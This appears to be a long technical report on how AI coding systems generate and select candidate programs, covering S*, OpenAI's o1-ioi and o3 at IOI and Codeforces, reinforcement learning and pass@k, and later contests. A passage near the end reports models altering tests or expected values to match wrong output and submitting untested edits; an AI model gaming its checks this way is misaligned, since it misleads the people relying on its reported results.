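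For "Backspace", the model might be comparing a correct program with the one that checks whether s ends in t. If it proposes "abc" and "a" as input, one program prints YES and the other prints NO. The model then only has to decide whether a typist can get "a" from "abc", which is much easier than deciding whether a whole program is correct. If both programs print the same answer for its input, the outputs don't help it choose between them.

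Li, Cao and colleagues compared this procedure with other selection rules on a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems. Each model wrote eight candidates and repaired them, and every rule first discarded those that failed the public tests. The table shows the share of problems solved with one submission.

| Selection rule | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview | Average |
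|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 42.3% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.3% | 53.8% |
| Generated tests | 42.3% | 57.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% | 55.3% |
| Judging model alone | 42.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 68.6% | 55.7% |
| S\* selection | 44.5% | 58.3% | 57.3% | 69.7% | 57.5% |

The four results for generated tests in the paper's table average 55.3%, and none is below the random pick. The paper, however, gives the average as 53.1% and concludes that generated tests did not improve on the random pick. (Its other averages match the table to within 0.1 points.) By the table's figures, generated tests and the judging model did about equally well, and which did better depended on the model that wrote the candidates.

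S\* selection was best for all four models, scoring 2.2 to 5.4 points higher than the random pick. The evidence is limited because the researchers ran each experiment once and chose their settings on the same version of the benchmark.

These gains are much smaller than the whole system's. On the 511 LiveCodeBench problems from the majority-vote experiment, S\* raised GPT-4o mini's solve rate from 40.9% to 61.3%. But S\* also used public tests to repair and filter programs, which the majority vote did not, so most of its 14.7-point lead over the majority vote may have little to do with how it compares programs.

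On the 165 test problems of CodeContests, S\* raised o1-mini's solve rate from 32.7% to 48.5%. Perfect selection from the same candidates would have solved 58.2%, so S\* solved about 80 of the 96 problems for which it had a correct candidate. With GPT-4o mini, it solved 38 of 47 such problems. These results suggest that selection from a small pool of repaired programs can work well even with a single submission, though a pool of 16 is far easier to search than the thousands of programs left after AlphaCode's filtering.

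Comparing every pair of clusters also takes more computation as the pool grows, from 45 comparisons for 10 clusters to 4,950 for 100. S\* has no way to select a fast program over a slow one in the same cluster.

In its own experiments, DiffCodeGen beat SkyCoder, a variant of S\* that does not use public tests, on every model. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* describes SkyCoder as giving points to candidates whose outputs match. Both methods therefore relied on agreement between programs, so the comparison does not settle whether execution is better than judgment.

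Systems can also combine these signals. OpenAI's o1-ioi used a weighted score, and GenCluster, which Samadi and colleagues built for IOI problems, ran a tournament between behavioural clusters.

All these rules leave the model that writes the programs unchanged, and the system has to repeat the selection for every new problem. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026) instead introduces DuST, a method that runs the candidates to find out which are better, then trains the model on these comparisons to improve both how it judges programs and how it writes them. The goal is for a single program from the trained model to be nearly as accurate as the one the original model would choose from a whole pool.

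## How did o1-ioi choose its submissions at IOI 2024?

In September 2024, OpenAI entered its o1-ioi system in the International Olympiad in Informatics in Alexandria, Egypt. The system used a version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with extra training on programming. It chose submissions much as AlphaCode 2 did, by sampling thousands of candidate programs, clustering them by behaviour and ranking the clusters. OpenAI also published what random submissions from the same system would have scored, so readers can estimate the effect of selection, which they cannot do for AlphaCode 2.

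AlphaCode's model wrote a program straight away, but o1 first writes a long chain of thought. Reinforcement learning taught it to notice its own mistakes, split a problem into parts and give up on an approach that isn't working. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, o1 can also run code while it works on an answer, so it can check whether its program compiles and passes the tests in the problem statement, then revise it. A candidate from o1 may therefore have been revised two or three times before it is submitted for selection, unlike AlphaCode's.

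To make o1-ioi, OpenAI continued training o1 with reinforcement learning, emphasizing difficult programming problems. The model learned to write and run C++ and to format its answers as the olympiad requires. In a talk a month after the contest, published as OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), the researcher Ahmed El-Kishky said the team had customized o1 "a little bit for programming", but The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) describes the model as heavily fine-tuned. OpenAI did not publish how many problems or how much computation it used for the extra training.

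### Splitting each problem into subtasks

OpenAI treated each subtask as a separate problem because the IOI counts a contestant's best result on each one. For each subtask, it removed the information about the others from a copy of the problem statement and had the model write 10,000 candidate programs from that copy.

An invented problem, much easier than a real one, shows why this helps. The input is a list of whole numbers, and the program must print the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. A run has at least one number. For the list 2, −5, 4, −1, 3, the answer is 6, from the run 4, −1, 3. The problem has three subtasks:

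| Program | Subtask 1: at most 100 numbers (20 points) | Subtask 2: up to 200,000 numbers, none negative (30 points) | Subtask 3: up to 200,000 numbers (50 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every run | solved | too slow | too slow |
| Adds up the whole list | wrong | solved | wrong |
| Fast, but prints 0 if every number is negative | wrong | solved | wrong |
| Fast and correct | solved | solved | solved |

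A program can try all 5,050 runs in a list of 100 numbers, but a list of 200,000 has about 20 billion, so it needs a faster solution. A model given the full statement may attempt the fast solution every time and get it wrong. Given only the first subtask, it may instead write the simple program, which is enough to earn 20 points.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives two different sizes for the pool of candidate programs. The pool is 10,000 per subtask in its description of the strategy and its later comparison with another model, but 10,000 per problem in its account of the contest. A problem with seven subtasks would have 70,000 candidates if the figure is per subtask and 10,000 if it is per problem.

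### Generators and validators

OpenAI had its model write random input generators in C++ for each subtask, whereas AlphaCode's test inputs came directly from a language model. A generator can easily print 200,000 numbers, which a language model would otherwise have to write out one token at a time.

A generator can have bugs too, so the model also wrote validators for each subtask, and the system kept an input if at least 75% of them accepted it. Samadi and colleagues reused this rule in GenCluster and told their model that a validator must also check that the input has no extra data at the end.

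Suppose the model writes 20 validators for the first subtask, and two of them wrongly reject lists with a single number. The other 18, or 90%, accept such a list, so the system keeps it. If all 20 had to agree, the system would discard every single-number list, and very short lists are a common source of errors. But the vote can't correct a mistake that most validators share. If 15 of the 20 validators for subtask 2 don't check for negative numbers, invalid lists will get through.

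Invalid inputs could do more harm here than in AlphaCode. The program that adds up the whole list fully solves subtask 2, where no number is negative. A single input with a negative number would separate it from the other correct programs for that subtask. Each subtask therefore needs inputs that meet its constraints.

OpenAI clustered the candidates for each subtask by their outputs on 256 accepted inputs, compared with 50 in AlphaCode. A mistake that affects one random input in a hundred has a 61% chance of affecting none of 50 inputs, but only an 8% chance of affecting none of 256. Samadi and colleagues found that using more inputs also splits the candidates into more clusters, which leaves more to choose from.

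In "Message", one of the six problems in 2024, a program has to send data through a partly sabotaged channel. Two correct programs may encode the same data differently, and OpenAI did not explain how it clustered programs for such a problem.

### Ranking the clusters

The system scored each candidate on three things: a learned scoring function's estimate of its quality, its errors on the generated inputs, and its failures on the public tests. A cluster's score was the average score of its programs, minus a penalty for each program the system had already submitted from it. OpenAI gave this description in words, but one way to write it is

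S(C) = average of [q(x) − a·e(x) − b·f(x)] over all programs x in C, minus c·m.

Here q(x) is the learned estimate, e(x) measures errors on the generated inputs, f(x) measures failures on the public tests, and m is the number of earlier submissions from cluster C. The weights a, b and c scale the penalties. The errors in e(x) are presumably crashes and timeouts, because nobody knows the correct outputs for the generated inputs.

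AlphaCode discarded every program that failed a public test. The o1-ioi strategy only lowered such a program's score, although a large enough penalty b would have nearly the same effect as discarding it.

The score also doesn't depend on a cluster's size, because it is an average over the programs, not a sum. A single promising program can rank above 3,000 that agree with one another. This is useful on hard subtasks, where correct programs may be rare and many wrong ones may be based on the same misunderstanding. But the average for a small cluster depends on very few estimates. If the scoring function badly overrates a wrong program that is alone in its cluster, no other estimates bring the average down.

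OpenAI set the weights by random search, trying many random combinations and keeping the one that scored best on problems from earlier olympiads. It scored each combination by simulating the whole submission process and counting the points. This requires the official tests, which the IOI makes available after the contest. Random search needs no theory of how the signals should combine, but each olympiad has only six problems, so the chosen weights may have done well partly by chance. OpenAI did not publish the weights or say how many years of problems it used.

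### Choosing the next submission

The system cycled through a problem's subtasks, starting with the hardest. On each turn, it submitted the highest-ranked program from the highest-ranked cluster for that subtask. Once a subtask had full marks, the system skipped it. A program that solves the hardest subtask often solves the easier ones too, so this order can save submissions.

For the invented problem, suppose the top cluster for subtask 3 contains fast programs that print 0 if every number is negative. This cluster has a score of 0.80, and the cluster of correct programs has a score of 0.70. Each earlier submission from a cluster lowers that cluster's score by 0.03.

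The system begins with subtask 3 and submits one of the faulty programs. The program fails subtasks 1 and 3 because the judge's tests include lists with only negative numbers. It still solves subtask 2 and earns 30 points. Subtask 2 now has full marks, so the system moves on to subtask 1. It submits the program that tries every run, which earns another 20 points.

When the system returns to subtask 3, it can use the outputs of the program that solved subtask 1 to filter the candidates. Every valid input for subtask 1 is also valid for subtask 3, so a correct program for subtask 3 must give the right outputs on the inputs generated for subtask 1. The system discards every candidate whose outputs on those inputs differ from those of the program that solved subtask 1. On the list −3, −1, that program prints −1 and the faulty programs print 0. If the generated inputs include a list like this,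 the system discards the whole faulty cluster. It then submits a program from the correct cluster and has all 100 points after three attempts.

Without this filter, the penalty would have lowered the faulty cluster's score only to 0.77, and that cluster would still have ranked first. The system would have submitted three more programs from it before its score fell to 0.68 and the system moved to the correct cluster.

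The filter helps because it supplies the correct outputs that generated tests normally lack. o1-ioi's outputs came from a program that had passed all the judge's tests for the solved subtask, while ALGO's came from a slow program that might be wrong. The filter works only when the harder subtask includes all the inputs of the solved one. In the example, solving subtask 1 would not have helped with subtask 2, because many of subtask 1's lists contain negative numbers. The filter also shares ALGO's weakness on problems with several right answers.

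### The result in Alexandria

OpenAI entered o1-ioi with the IOI committee's permission and submitted its programs through a portal hosted by Wael Ewida, a member of the olympiad's technical committee. The system had ten hours and the same submission limit as the human contestants. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. The official cutoffs were 216.97 points for bronze and 359.71 for gold, so o1-ioi missed a bronze medal by about four points.

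The limit of 50 submissions mattered more to o1-ioi than to most human contestants. According to the IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2024), an organizer told team leaders that contestants very rarely reach it. On the first day, 370 contestants made just over 8,000 submissions on three problems, or about seven per contestant on each problem. Contestants can use a failed submission to improve their program. In the strategy OpenAI described, a verdict could change which candidate program o1-ioi submitted next, but the model did not write new programs in response.

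Days after the contest, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the score and compared it with two other ways of using the model:

| Submissions per problem | How the system chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | At random (average) | 156 |
| 50 | With the full strategy | 213 |
| 10,000 | Without a selection strategy | 362.14 |

o1-ioi's selection strategy scored 57 points more than random selection. Submitting 10,000 programs per problem raised the score by 206 points over random selection, enough for a gold medal. The strategy therefore achieved about 28% of that gain and scored 149 points less than the 10,000-program approach.

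OpenAI later published the programs behind the 362.14 points, and there are only ten of them:

| Problem | Programs | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Nile | 1 | 100 |
| Message | 1 | 79.64 |
| Tree | 2 | 30 |
| Hieroglyphs | 2 | 44 |
| Mosaic | 2 | 37 |
| Sphinx | 2 | 71.5 |

For "Sphinx", one program earned half marks on every subtask, or 50 points. The other earned full marks on three subtasks worth 43 points in total. Together they scored 71.5 points, which is the 43 points from those three subtasks plus half of the remaining 57.

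No problem needed more than two of these programs, so a system that picked the right ones could have won gold with ten submissions in total. A higher submission limit raised the score only because o1-ioi could not identify them among at least 60,000 programs.

How hard it was to find the programs that would have earned the missing 149 points depends on how many equally good programs the pool contained. If only one program in 10,000 was good enough, a random set of 50 would have a 0.5% chance of including it. If 100 were, the chance of including at least one would be about 40%. OpenAI did not publish these counts, so outsiders can't tell whether the missing points depended on a few rare programs or on common ones that the strategy ranked too low.

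The 28% figure is approximate because it compares a score from a single contest (213) with an average over random choices (156). Also, if the pool held 10,000 candidates for each subtask, the 10,000 submissions per problem that scored 362.14 did not include them all, so the best possible score could have been higher and the recovered share smaller.

A later experiment raises doubts about how much the more elaborate parts of the strategy contributed. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) tested more than 40 models on the 2024 problems with 50 candidates per subtask. Like OpenAI, it divided each problem into subtasks and submitted programs for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest. But instead of using OpenAI's ranking, it favored programs with longer chains of thought. The ordinary o1 came very close to a bronze medal this way with 50 submissions per problem, and o1-ioi had come similarly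 close with 200 times as many candidates per subtask.

The comparison is imperfect because Hugging Face ran its test six months after the olympiad, when the problems were already public, and may have used a later version of o1 than the one OpenAI started from. OpenAI did not test its model with a simpler strategy at the IOI, so nobody knows how many of the 57 points came from clustering, the learned score or any other single part of its strategy.

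### The steps behind the Codeforces rating

For Codeforces, OpenAI did publish intermediate results. It simulated Division 1 contests from December 2023 and 2024, which are harder than the division 2 rounds that made up most of AlphaCode 2's evaluation. It used full sets of tests and allowed ten submissions per problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports a rating for each stage between o1 and the complete system:

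| System | Rating | Competitors outperformed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% | – |
| With further training on programming | 1807 | 93% | 134 |
| And a filter on the public tests | 2092 | 96% | 285 |
| With the full strategy | 2214 | 98% | 122 |

The extra training accounts for about a quarter of the total gain of 541 rating points, and selection accounts for the rest. The largest gain, 285 points, came from the simplest rule, which was to reject every program that failed a public test. Under the usual rating formula, a contestant with a 285-point lead over another finishes ahead about 84% of the time. Clustering, the learned score and the rest of the strategy together added less than half as much as this filter.

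The filter's gain is a little surprising because the model could already run its programs on the public tests while writing them. Many of its final programs must still have failed those tests. Part of the gain also comes from drawing more candidates than the ten the model may submit, which helps only if the system can filter them. OpenAI did not say how many candidates it drew per problem in these simulations.

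The figures also depend on the order in which OpenAI added the steps. The filter came first, so the other steps could improve only on its results. If OpenAI had started with clustering and the learned score, those steps might have removed many of the same bad programs, and the filter would have looked less important.

Hugging Face showed the limits of such a filter with seven Codeforces problems. For each one, R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had written a program that passed all the publicly available tests. All seven programs failed when Hugging Face submitted them to the site. Seven chosen examples are weak evidence of how often this happens, but a system needs more than a filter to handle such cases.

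o1-ioi outperformed 98% of competitors on Codeforces but only about half at the IOI, where the field is more selective. Anyone can register on Codeforces, but each country sends at most four students to the IOI, usually after several rounds of national selection. The Codeforces result also comes from a simulation, while the IOI result comes from a live contest.

The ratings also allow a rough comparison between selection and the training that produced o1. In the same simulations, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, had a rating of 808. That is 865 points below o1, more than twice the 407 points that the filter and the full strategy added to o1-ioi. GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways, so the gap cannot all be attributed to reasoning. But o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, later passed the gold threshold on the 2024 olympiad problems with 50 submissions per problem and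 a much simpler selection rule.

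## Did o3 learn to replace the hand-built strategy?

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI researchers tested early versions of o3 on the same problems as o1-ioi. They concluded that o3 had developed useful test-time strategies of its own during reinforcement learning, and that these "eliminated the need" for o1-ioi's hand-built clustering and selection.

o3 scored higher with a very simple selection rule than o1-ioi did with an elaborate one. OpenAI did not report testing o3 with the elaborate strategy, so it is unclear whether that strategy would still have helped.

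On the simulated Codeforces contests, o3 reached a rating of 2724, ahead of 99.8% of competitors, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi with its full strategy. OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the 200 best active participants. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the human contestants who had solved the problem after the same number of failed attempts, so the rating gives o3 no credit for working faster than people.

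For the olympiad, the researchers gave a later version of o3 the six IOI 2024 problems after the contest, presenting each problem whole instead of one subtask at a time. They drew 1,024 candidates per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. These earned 395.64 points, above the gold cutoff of 359.71.

o3 must have written better candidates than o1-ioi, because better selection alone cannot explain this score. o1-ioi earned 362.14 points when it submitted 10,000 programs per problem, so even a perfect choice among those programs would have earned no more.

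### A fast program checked against a slow one

o3 may have improved its candidates partly by testing them more thoroughly before it answers. According to OpenAI, when a solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second, brute-force solution and compares their outputs. The paper includes one such test, which o3 wrote in Python.

The problem gives a string s and two whole numbers, m and k. To judge by the code, the answer is the k-th entry in a list of "labels" that depends on s and m. The slow solution produces the whole list, and the main solution returns only the k-th entry. The test then works as follows:

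1. It goes through every string length n from 1 to 4 and every m from 1 to n, which makes ten combinations. For each, it creates a random string of the letters a and b.
2. It runs the slow solution on the string to get the list of labels.
3. It picks three values of k, for the first label, one near the middle and the last, and asks the main solution for each of them.
4. If an answer differs from the slow solution's, it prints the string, the numbers and both answers, and stops. If all the answers match, it prints "random small tests passed", as it did in this case.

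The test makes 30 comparisons, some of them repeats because the shortest lists have only one label. ALGO builds this technique around a model, and human contestants use it on their own solutions. o3 used it without a separate program to direct it.

Passing such a test is useful but limited evidence. As with ALGO, the short inputs cannot expose a slow program, and both solutions may rest on the same misreading of the problem. The test would also miss a mistake that appears only when the input contains a third letter. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) found that random inputs did much worse than carefully designed tests on several sets of contest problems. OpenAI did not publish how often o3 ran such a test, or whether the candidates that passed one were correct more often than the rest.

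The test also serves a different purpose from o1-ioi's clustering. It can help o3 improve a single candidate before finishing it, which raises the share of correct programs among the 1,024 candidates. It does not compare the candidates with one another, so another method is still needed to choose which 50 to submit. OpenAI described the test as a partial implementation of o1-ioi's strategy.

### Selection on Codeforces

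On Codeforces, o3 had more help choosing which programs to submit than the paper's main claim suggests. According to the appendix, OpenAI drew 1,162 candidates per problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function, and submitted up to ten. The o1-ioi strategy also included a learned scoring function.

The appendix lists how many of the 1,162 candidates were correct for each of the 102 problems. Adding up these figures shows how much the ranking contributed:

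| Submissions per problem | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One random candidate | 46 (expected) | 45% |
| Ten random candidates | 62 (expected) | 61% |
| The top-ranked candidate | 62 | 61% |
| The ten top-ranked candidates | 73 | 72% |
| All 1,162 candidates | 79 | 77% |

One submission chosen by ranking solved as many problems as ten chosen at random. Ten submissions chosen by ranking solved 11 more problems than ten random ones and came within six problems of perfect selection.

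The ranking helped most on problems with few correct programs. Thirteen of the problems had between one and 14 correct candidates. Ten random picks per problem would have solved fewer than one of these 13 on average, but the ranked submissions solved seven. On one problem rated 2300, only six candidates were correct, and the scoring function ranked one of them first.

o3's own checks therefore did not make selection unnecessary on Codeforces. The rating of 2724 comes from a strong model together with a ranking step, and OpenAI did not publish a rating without that step. The claim that o3 did without strategies designed by people is still defensible in a narrow sense, because the scoring function was learned. But people decided to draw over a thousand candidates and rank them.

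### What the IOI experiment left out

The IOI experiment used no learned ranking, so it is the better test of OpenAI's claim. Even there, a rule chosen by people picked the 50 submissions. The published scores leave half of the useful comparisons empty (a dash means that OpenAI gave no figure):

| Submissions per problem | o1-ioi | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 156 | – |
| 50 that used the most computation | – | 395.64 |
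| 50 chosen by the o1-ioi strategy | 213 | – |
| 10,000 for o1-ioi, all 1,024 for o3 | 362.14 | – |

The most informative missing figure is o3's score with 50 random submissions. If it were about 390, the choice of submissions would hardly matter, and training would have replaced selection on these problems. If it were about 250, the simple rule would account for much of o3's score. OpenAI could calculate this figure without generating new candidates, by running all 1,024 on the official tests and averaging the scores of random sets of 50.

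Applying o1-ioi's strategy to o3's candidates would show whether clustering and reranking had become redundant. A score near o3's own 396 would suggest that they had. A higher score, such as 450, would mean that o3 still benefited from the strategy, even though it could win gold without it. Scoring all 1,024 candidates would show the most points that any selection method could have added.

Testing o1-ioi with the simpler rule would show whether the elaborate strategy was ever much better. Hugging Face's experiment gives some reason to doubt that it was, because the ordinary o1 came close to o1-ioi's score with a similar rule and far fewer candidates.

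None of these comparisons would show why o3's candidates were better. o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1, and the version that attempted the IOI problems had newer training data than the one in the Codeforces test. The prompts also changed. OpenAI could isolate the effect of the brute-force checks by having o3 attempt the same problems without running code, or with permission to run only the public tests. It could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing versions from different stages of one training run, with the same prompts and selection rule.

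### New ability or rare answers made common?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score in two ways. It can teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it can make the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, for example by raising its success rate from one attempt in a thousand to most attempts.

Pass@k with a large k helps to tell these apart. Suppose that before training, a model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts. Training raises the rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, which looks like a large gain in ability. With 256 attempts, however, the original model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model always fails on one of them, so average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

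Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several families of openly available models. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead of its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, the share of training problems solved with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

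The results on code were similar. One comparison used a seven-billion-parameter model before and after 832 steps of reinforcement learning on 12,000 programming problems. The other used DeepCoder-14B and the model it was trained from. Both pairs attempted 279 LiveCodeBench problems published between August 2024 and January 2025. The starting models could also solve almost all the problems that the trained models solved.

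Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods help a model find solutions it could already produce more efficiently, but do not teach it new kinds of reasoning. A distilled model, which is trained on a stronger model's written solutions, did solve more problems than its starting model, even when both were allowed many attempts per problem.

In the code experiments, both starting models had already been trained beyond the base stage. One had learned to follow instructions, and the other had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek's R1, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore measures the effect of an additional round of training. Yue and colleagues argued that a program can hardly pass all the tests by guesswork, but Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, criticized LiveCodeBench for weak tests that let wrong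 programs pass. These false positives may have inflated the scores at large k, and nobody knows whether they favoured the starting models.

k is also useful only up to a point, because with unlimited attempts every model would solve every problem and training could never add anything. Yet a method that raised the chance of a correct program from one in 10^30 to one in ten would, in practice, create a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledged this and stayed within about a thousand attempts, where the starting models already produced correct answers.

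Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k often falls, but argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a lower average can hide real gains. Training typically samples only eight or 16 answers per problem. If one of eight is correct, the model probably solves the problem about one time in eight, and would almost never fail 256 times in a row. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the model to a few kinds of answer and make it worse at other problems.

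They tested this by training a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks. These updates had no correct answers to reinforce, so they could only make wrong ones less likely.

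Chen, Zheng and colleagues also observed that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although the model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes may be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 60% of the time, so the problem can appear newly solvable even if the model hasn't improved. The selective training is stronger evidence because it raised the overall rate, but it was done on mathematics, and whether it would work for contest programs is an open question.

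*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the losses, centred on problems that the original model rarely solves. If one answer in 100 is correct, a batch of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time, so training can settle on a wrong approach before it encounters the right one.

Longer or better-chosen training may produce different results. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used synthetic families of programming problems and reported that a model can improve suddenly after long training, so a short experiment might miss the gain. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may unlock new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained at a much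 larger scale could overtake the starting model.

Making rare correct answers common is valuable in itself for a contest system. If training raises the chance that a candidate is correct from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the chance that at least one of ten random submissions is correct rises from 1% to 65%. So even if Yue and colleagues are right, training can replace much of the selection. On their account, though, it could not solve problems for which a very large pool of programs from the original model contains no correct one.

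No published experiment shows which of these describes o3. It scored higher on the IOI problems than o1-ioi did with 10,000 submissions per problem, which suggests new ability. But o3 did not start from o1-ioi. To find out, OpenAI would have to sample thousands of programs from the model o3 did start from and check whether they solved the same subtasks.

### How reliable are a model's own checks?

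Early independent evidence came from LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests. In its first results, from June 2025, the best model was OpenAI's o4-mini-high. With one attempt and no way to run code, it solved 53.5% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, rated above 3000. The model's overall rating was 2116.

A group of olympiad medalists examined 125 failed submissions by o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, and 125 by people with similar ratings. The o3-mini set had 45 more submissions that failed the example tests in the problem statement. o3-mini could not run its programs. It could have worked through the examples in its chain of thought, since they were in the prompt, but long reasoning alone did not reliably catch errors that a single run would have exposed.

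OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with terminal access and several attempts. Zheng and colleagues tested the model at medium reasoning effort without a terminal, and its rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. They suspected that the remaining gap of almost 400 points came mainly from tools, which let the model compile its program, try the examples and check it against a brute-force solution.

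That explanation is plausible, but the gap does not measure the terminal's effect. The two ratings come from different evaluations, and Zheng and colleagues noted that some developers' methods add 200 to 300 points by ignoring the time people need to type. If OpenAI also ranked a large pool of candidates for o4-mini, as it had for o3, selection would account for some of the gap. A fair test would give the same model the same problems with and without a terminal.

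Without a terminal, o4-mini-high also made an unusual number of compilation errors. Zheng and colleagues guessed that during training it had learned to depend on the compiler to correct its mistakes. If so, training partly teaches a model to rely on tools, and it writes worse programs without them.

The scores from June 2025 no longer describe the best models. In June 2026, Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaderboard listed ratings of 2176 for GPT-5, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no separate results for hard problems. Under the benchmark's rating formula, the chance of solving a problem rated 3000 is 0.6% for a model rated 2116 and 34% for one rated 2887, so the old result of zero is very unlikely to hold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On LiveCodeBench, a separate and easier benchmark, Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first in September 2026, with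 90.5%.

Higher scores may come from better first attempts rather than better checking, but training on checking does seem to help. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes training a 36-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 contest problems. During training, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens. Adding an initial phase of reinforcement learning on verification improved the trade-off between accuracy and reasoning length. Verification was a deliberate part of this training, whereas OpenAI described o3's checks as emerging on their own.

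A check is also more useful when it adds information that the model did not have while writing the program. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained a model to predict what its own programs would print. In one experiment, the model solved fewer problems when the example tests were removed from the problem statements, but using those tests to filter the finished programs recovered much of the loss. This suggests that tests the model has not yet seen may be better for choosing between candidates than tests it has already used. If so, a separate selection step could still help even after careful self-checking.

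Models also misuse their own tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 249 failed attempts by six models to write programs for finite element analysis, a method for simulating how structures respond to forces. In 30 attempts (12%), the model changed the test or its interpretation of the result to fit the program's output. In one case, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own wrong answer. In another 15 attempts (6%), the model edited the program after testing and submitted it without retesting it. The sample includes only failures and no contest problems, so these percentages don't measure how often a model's checks succeed. A contest judge would still reject such programs, but a system that selected candidates for passing their own tests could easily submit them.

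## Do the strongest closed systems still select among candidates?

OpenAI published sample sizes, selection rules and several comparison scores for o1-ioi and o3. It has described the systems it entered in later contests mostly in short posts and remarks by its researchers. Google DeepMind has said almost as little about the version of Gemini it entered in the 2025 ICPC finals.

### A model and a heuristic at IOI 2025

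OpenAI's system scored 533.29 of 600 points at the 2025 olympiad, above the gold cutoff of 438.3. It competed in an online track under the students' time limit and their limit of 50 submissions per problem. According to OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu, only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher.

The Decoder described a much simpler procedure than o1-ioi's. Several general-purpose reasoning models wrote the candidates, and another model and a basic heuristic chose which ones to submit. OpenAI had not trained any of the models for the informatics olympiad. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the strongest of them had recently earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the team used it unchanged.

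The system therefore still selected among candidates, but a model now handled much of the selection that had previously relied on clustering rules and weights tuned by people. OpenAI did not explain how the model or the heuristic worked. The model might have scored each program separately, compared programs in pairs or looked at test results. The heuristic might have been o3's rule of preferring candidates that used the most computation, or a minor rule such as skipping subtasks that already had full marks.

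OpenAI also did not say how many candidates it generated. Selection would not have mattered with 50 or fewer per problem, but with 10,000 it could have decided the medal, as it did for o1-ioi. OpenAI's use of a model to select candidates suggests that there were more than 50, but not how many more. Samadi and colleagues, who tried to reach gold with openly available models, noted that OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor its computing budget.

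Brown suggested that by the following year the model itself might outperform any scaffold the team could devise. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that calls a model, runs the programs it writes and decides what to do with the results.

### Twenty submissions at the ICPC finals

At the ICPC World Finals in Baku on 4 September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11, and OpenAI's system solved all 12. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and that the experimental model chose which ones to submit.

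On 11 problems, GPT-5 wrote the solution, and the first submission was correct. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 struggled with the hardest problem. The experimental model solved that problem itself on the system's ninth submission.

Eleven correct first submissions could mean that the experimental model was extremely good at choosing candidates, or that most of the candidates were correct anyway. Suppose 30% of GPT-5's candidates for each problem were correct. Random picks would then have been right on all 11 problems with probability 0.3^11, about two in a million, so the experimental model must have been very good at choosing. If 95% were correct, random picks would have had a 57% chance of the same result. OpenAI did not publish how many candidates each model wrote or how many were correct.

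Testing probably raised that share. Ten days after his first note, Willison added a statement by Ahmed El-Kishky that the models could compile and test their programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without internet access. The models could therefore correct many mistakes before the selecting model chose.

On the hardest problem, the selecting model submitted eight wrong programs before the right one. Under ICPC rules these added 160 penalty minutes, but the system would still have come first because no team solved 12 problems. OpenAI did not say where the ninth program came from. If it was already in the pool at the first attempt, the model would have submitted it sooner with a better ranking. If a model wrote it after the earlier rejections, the judge's verdicts may have helped improve the program, and the delay is weaker evidence of poor ranking.

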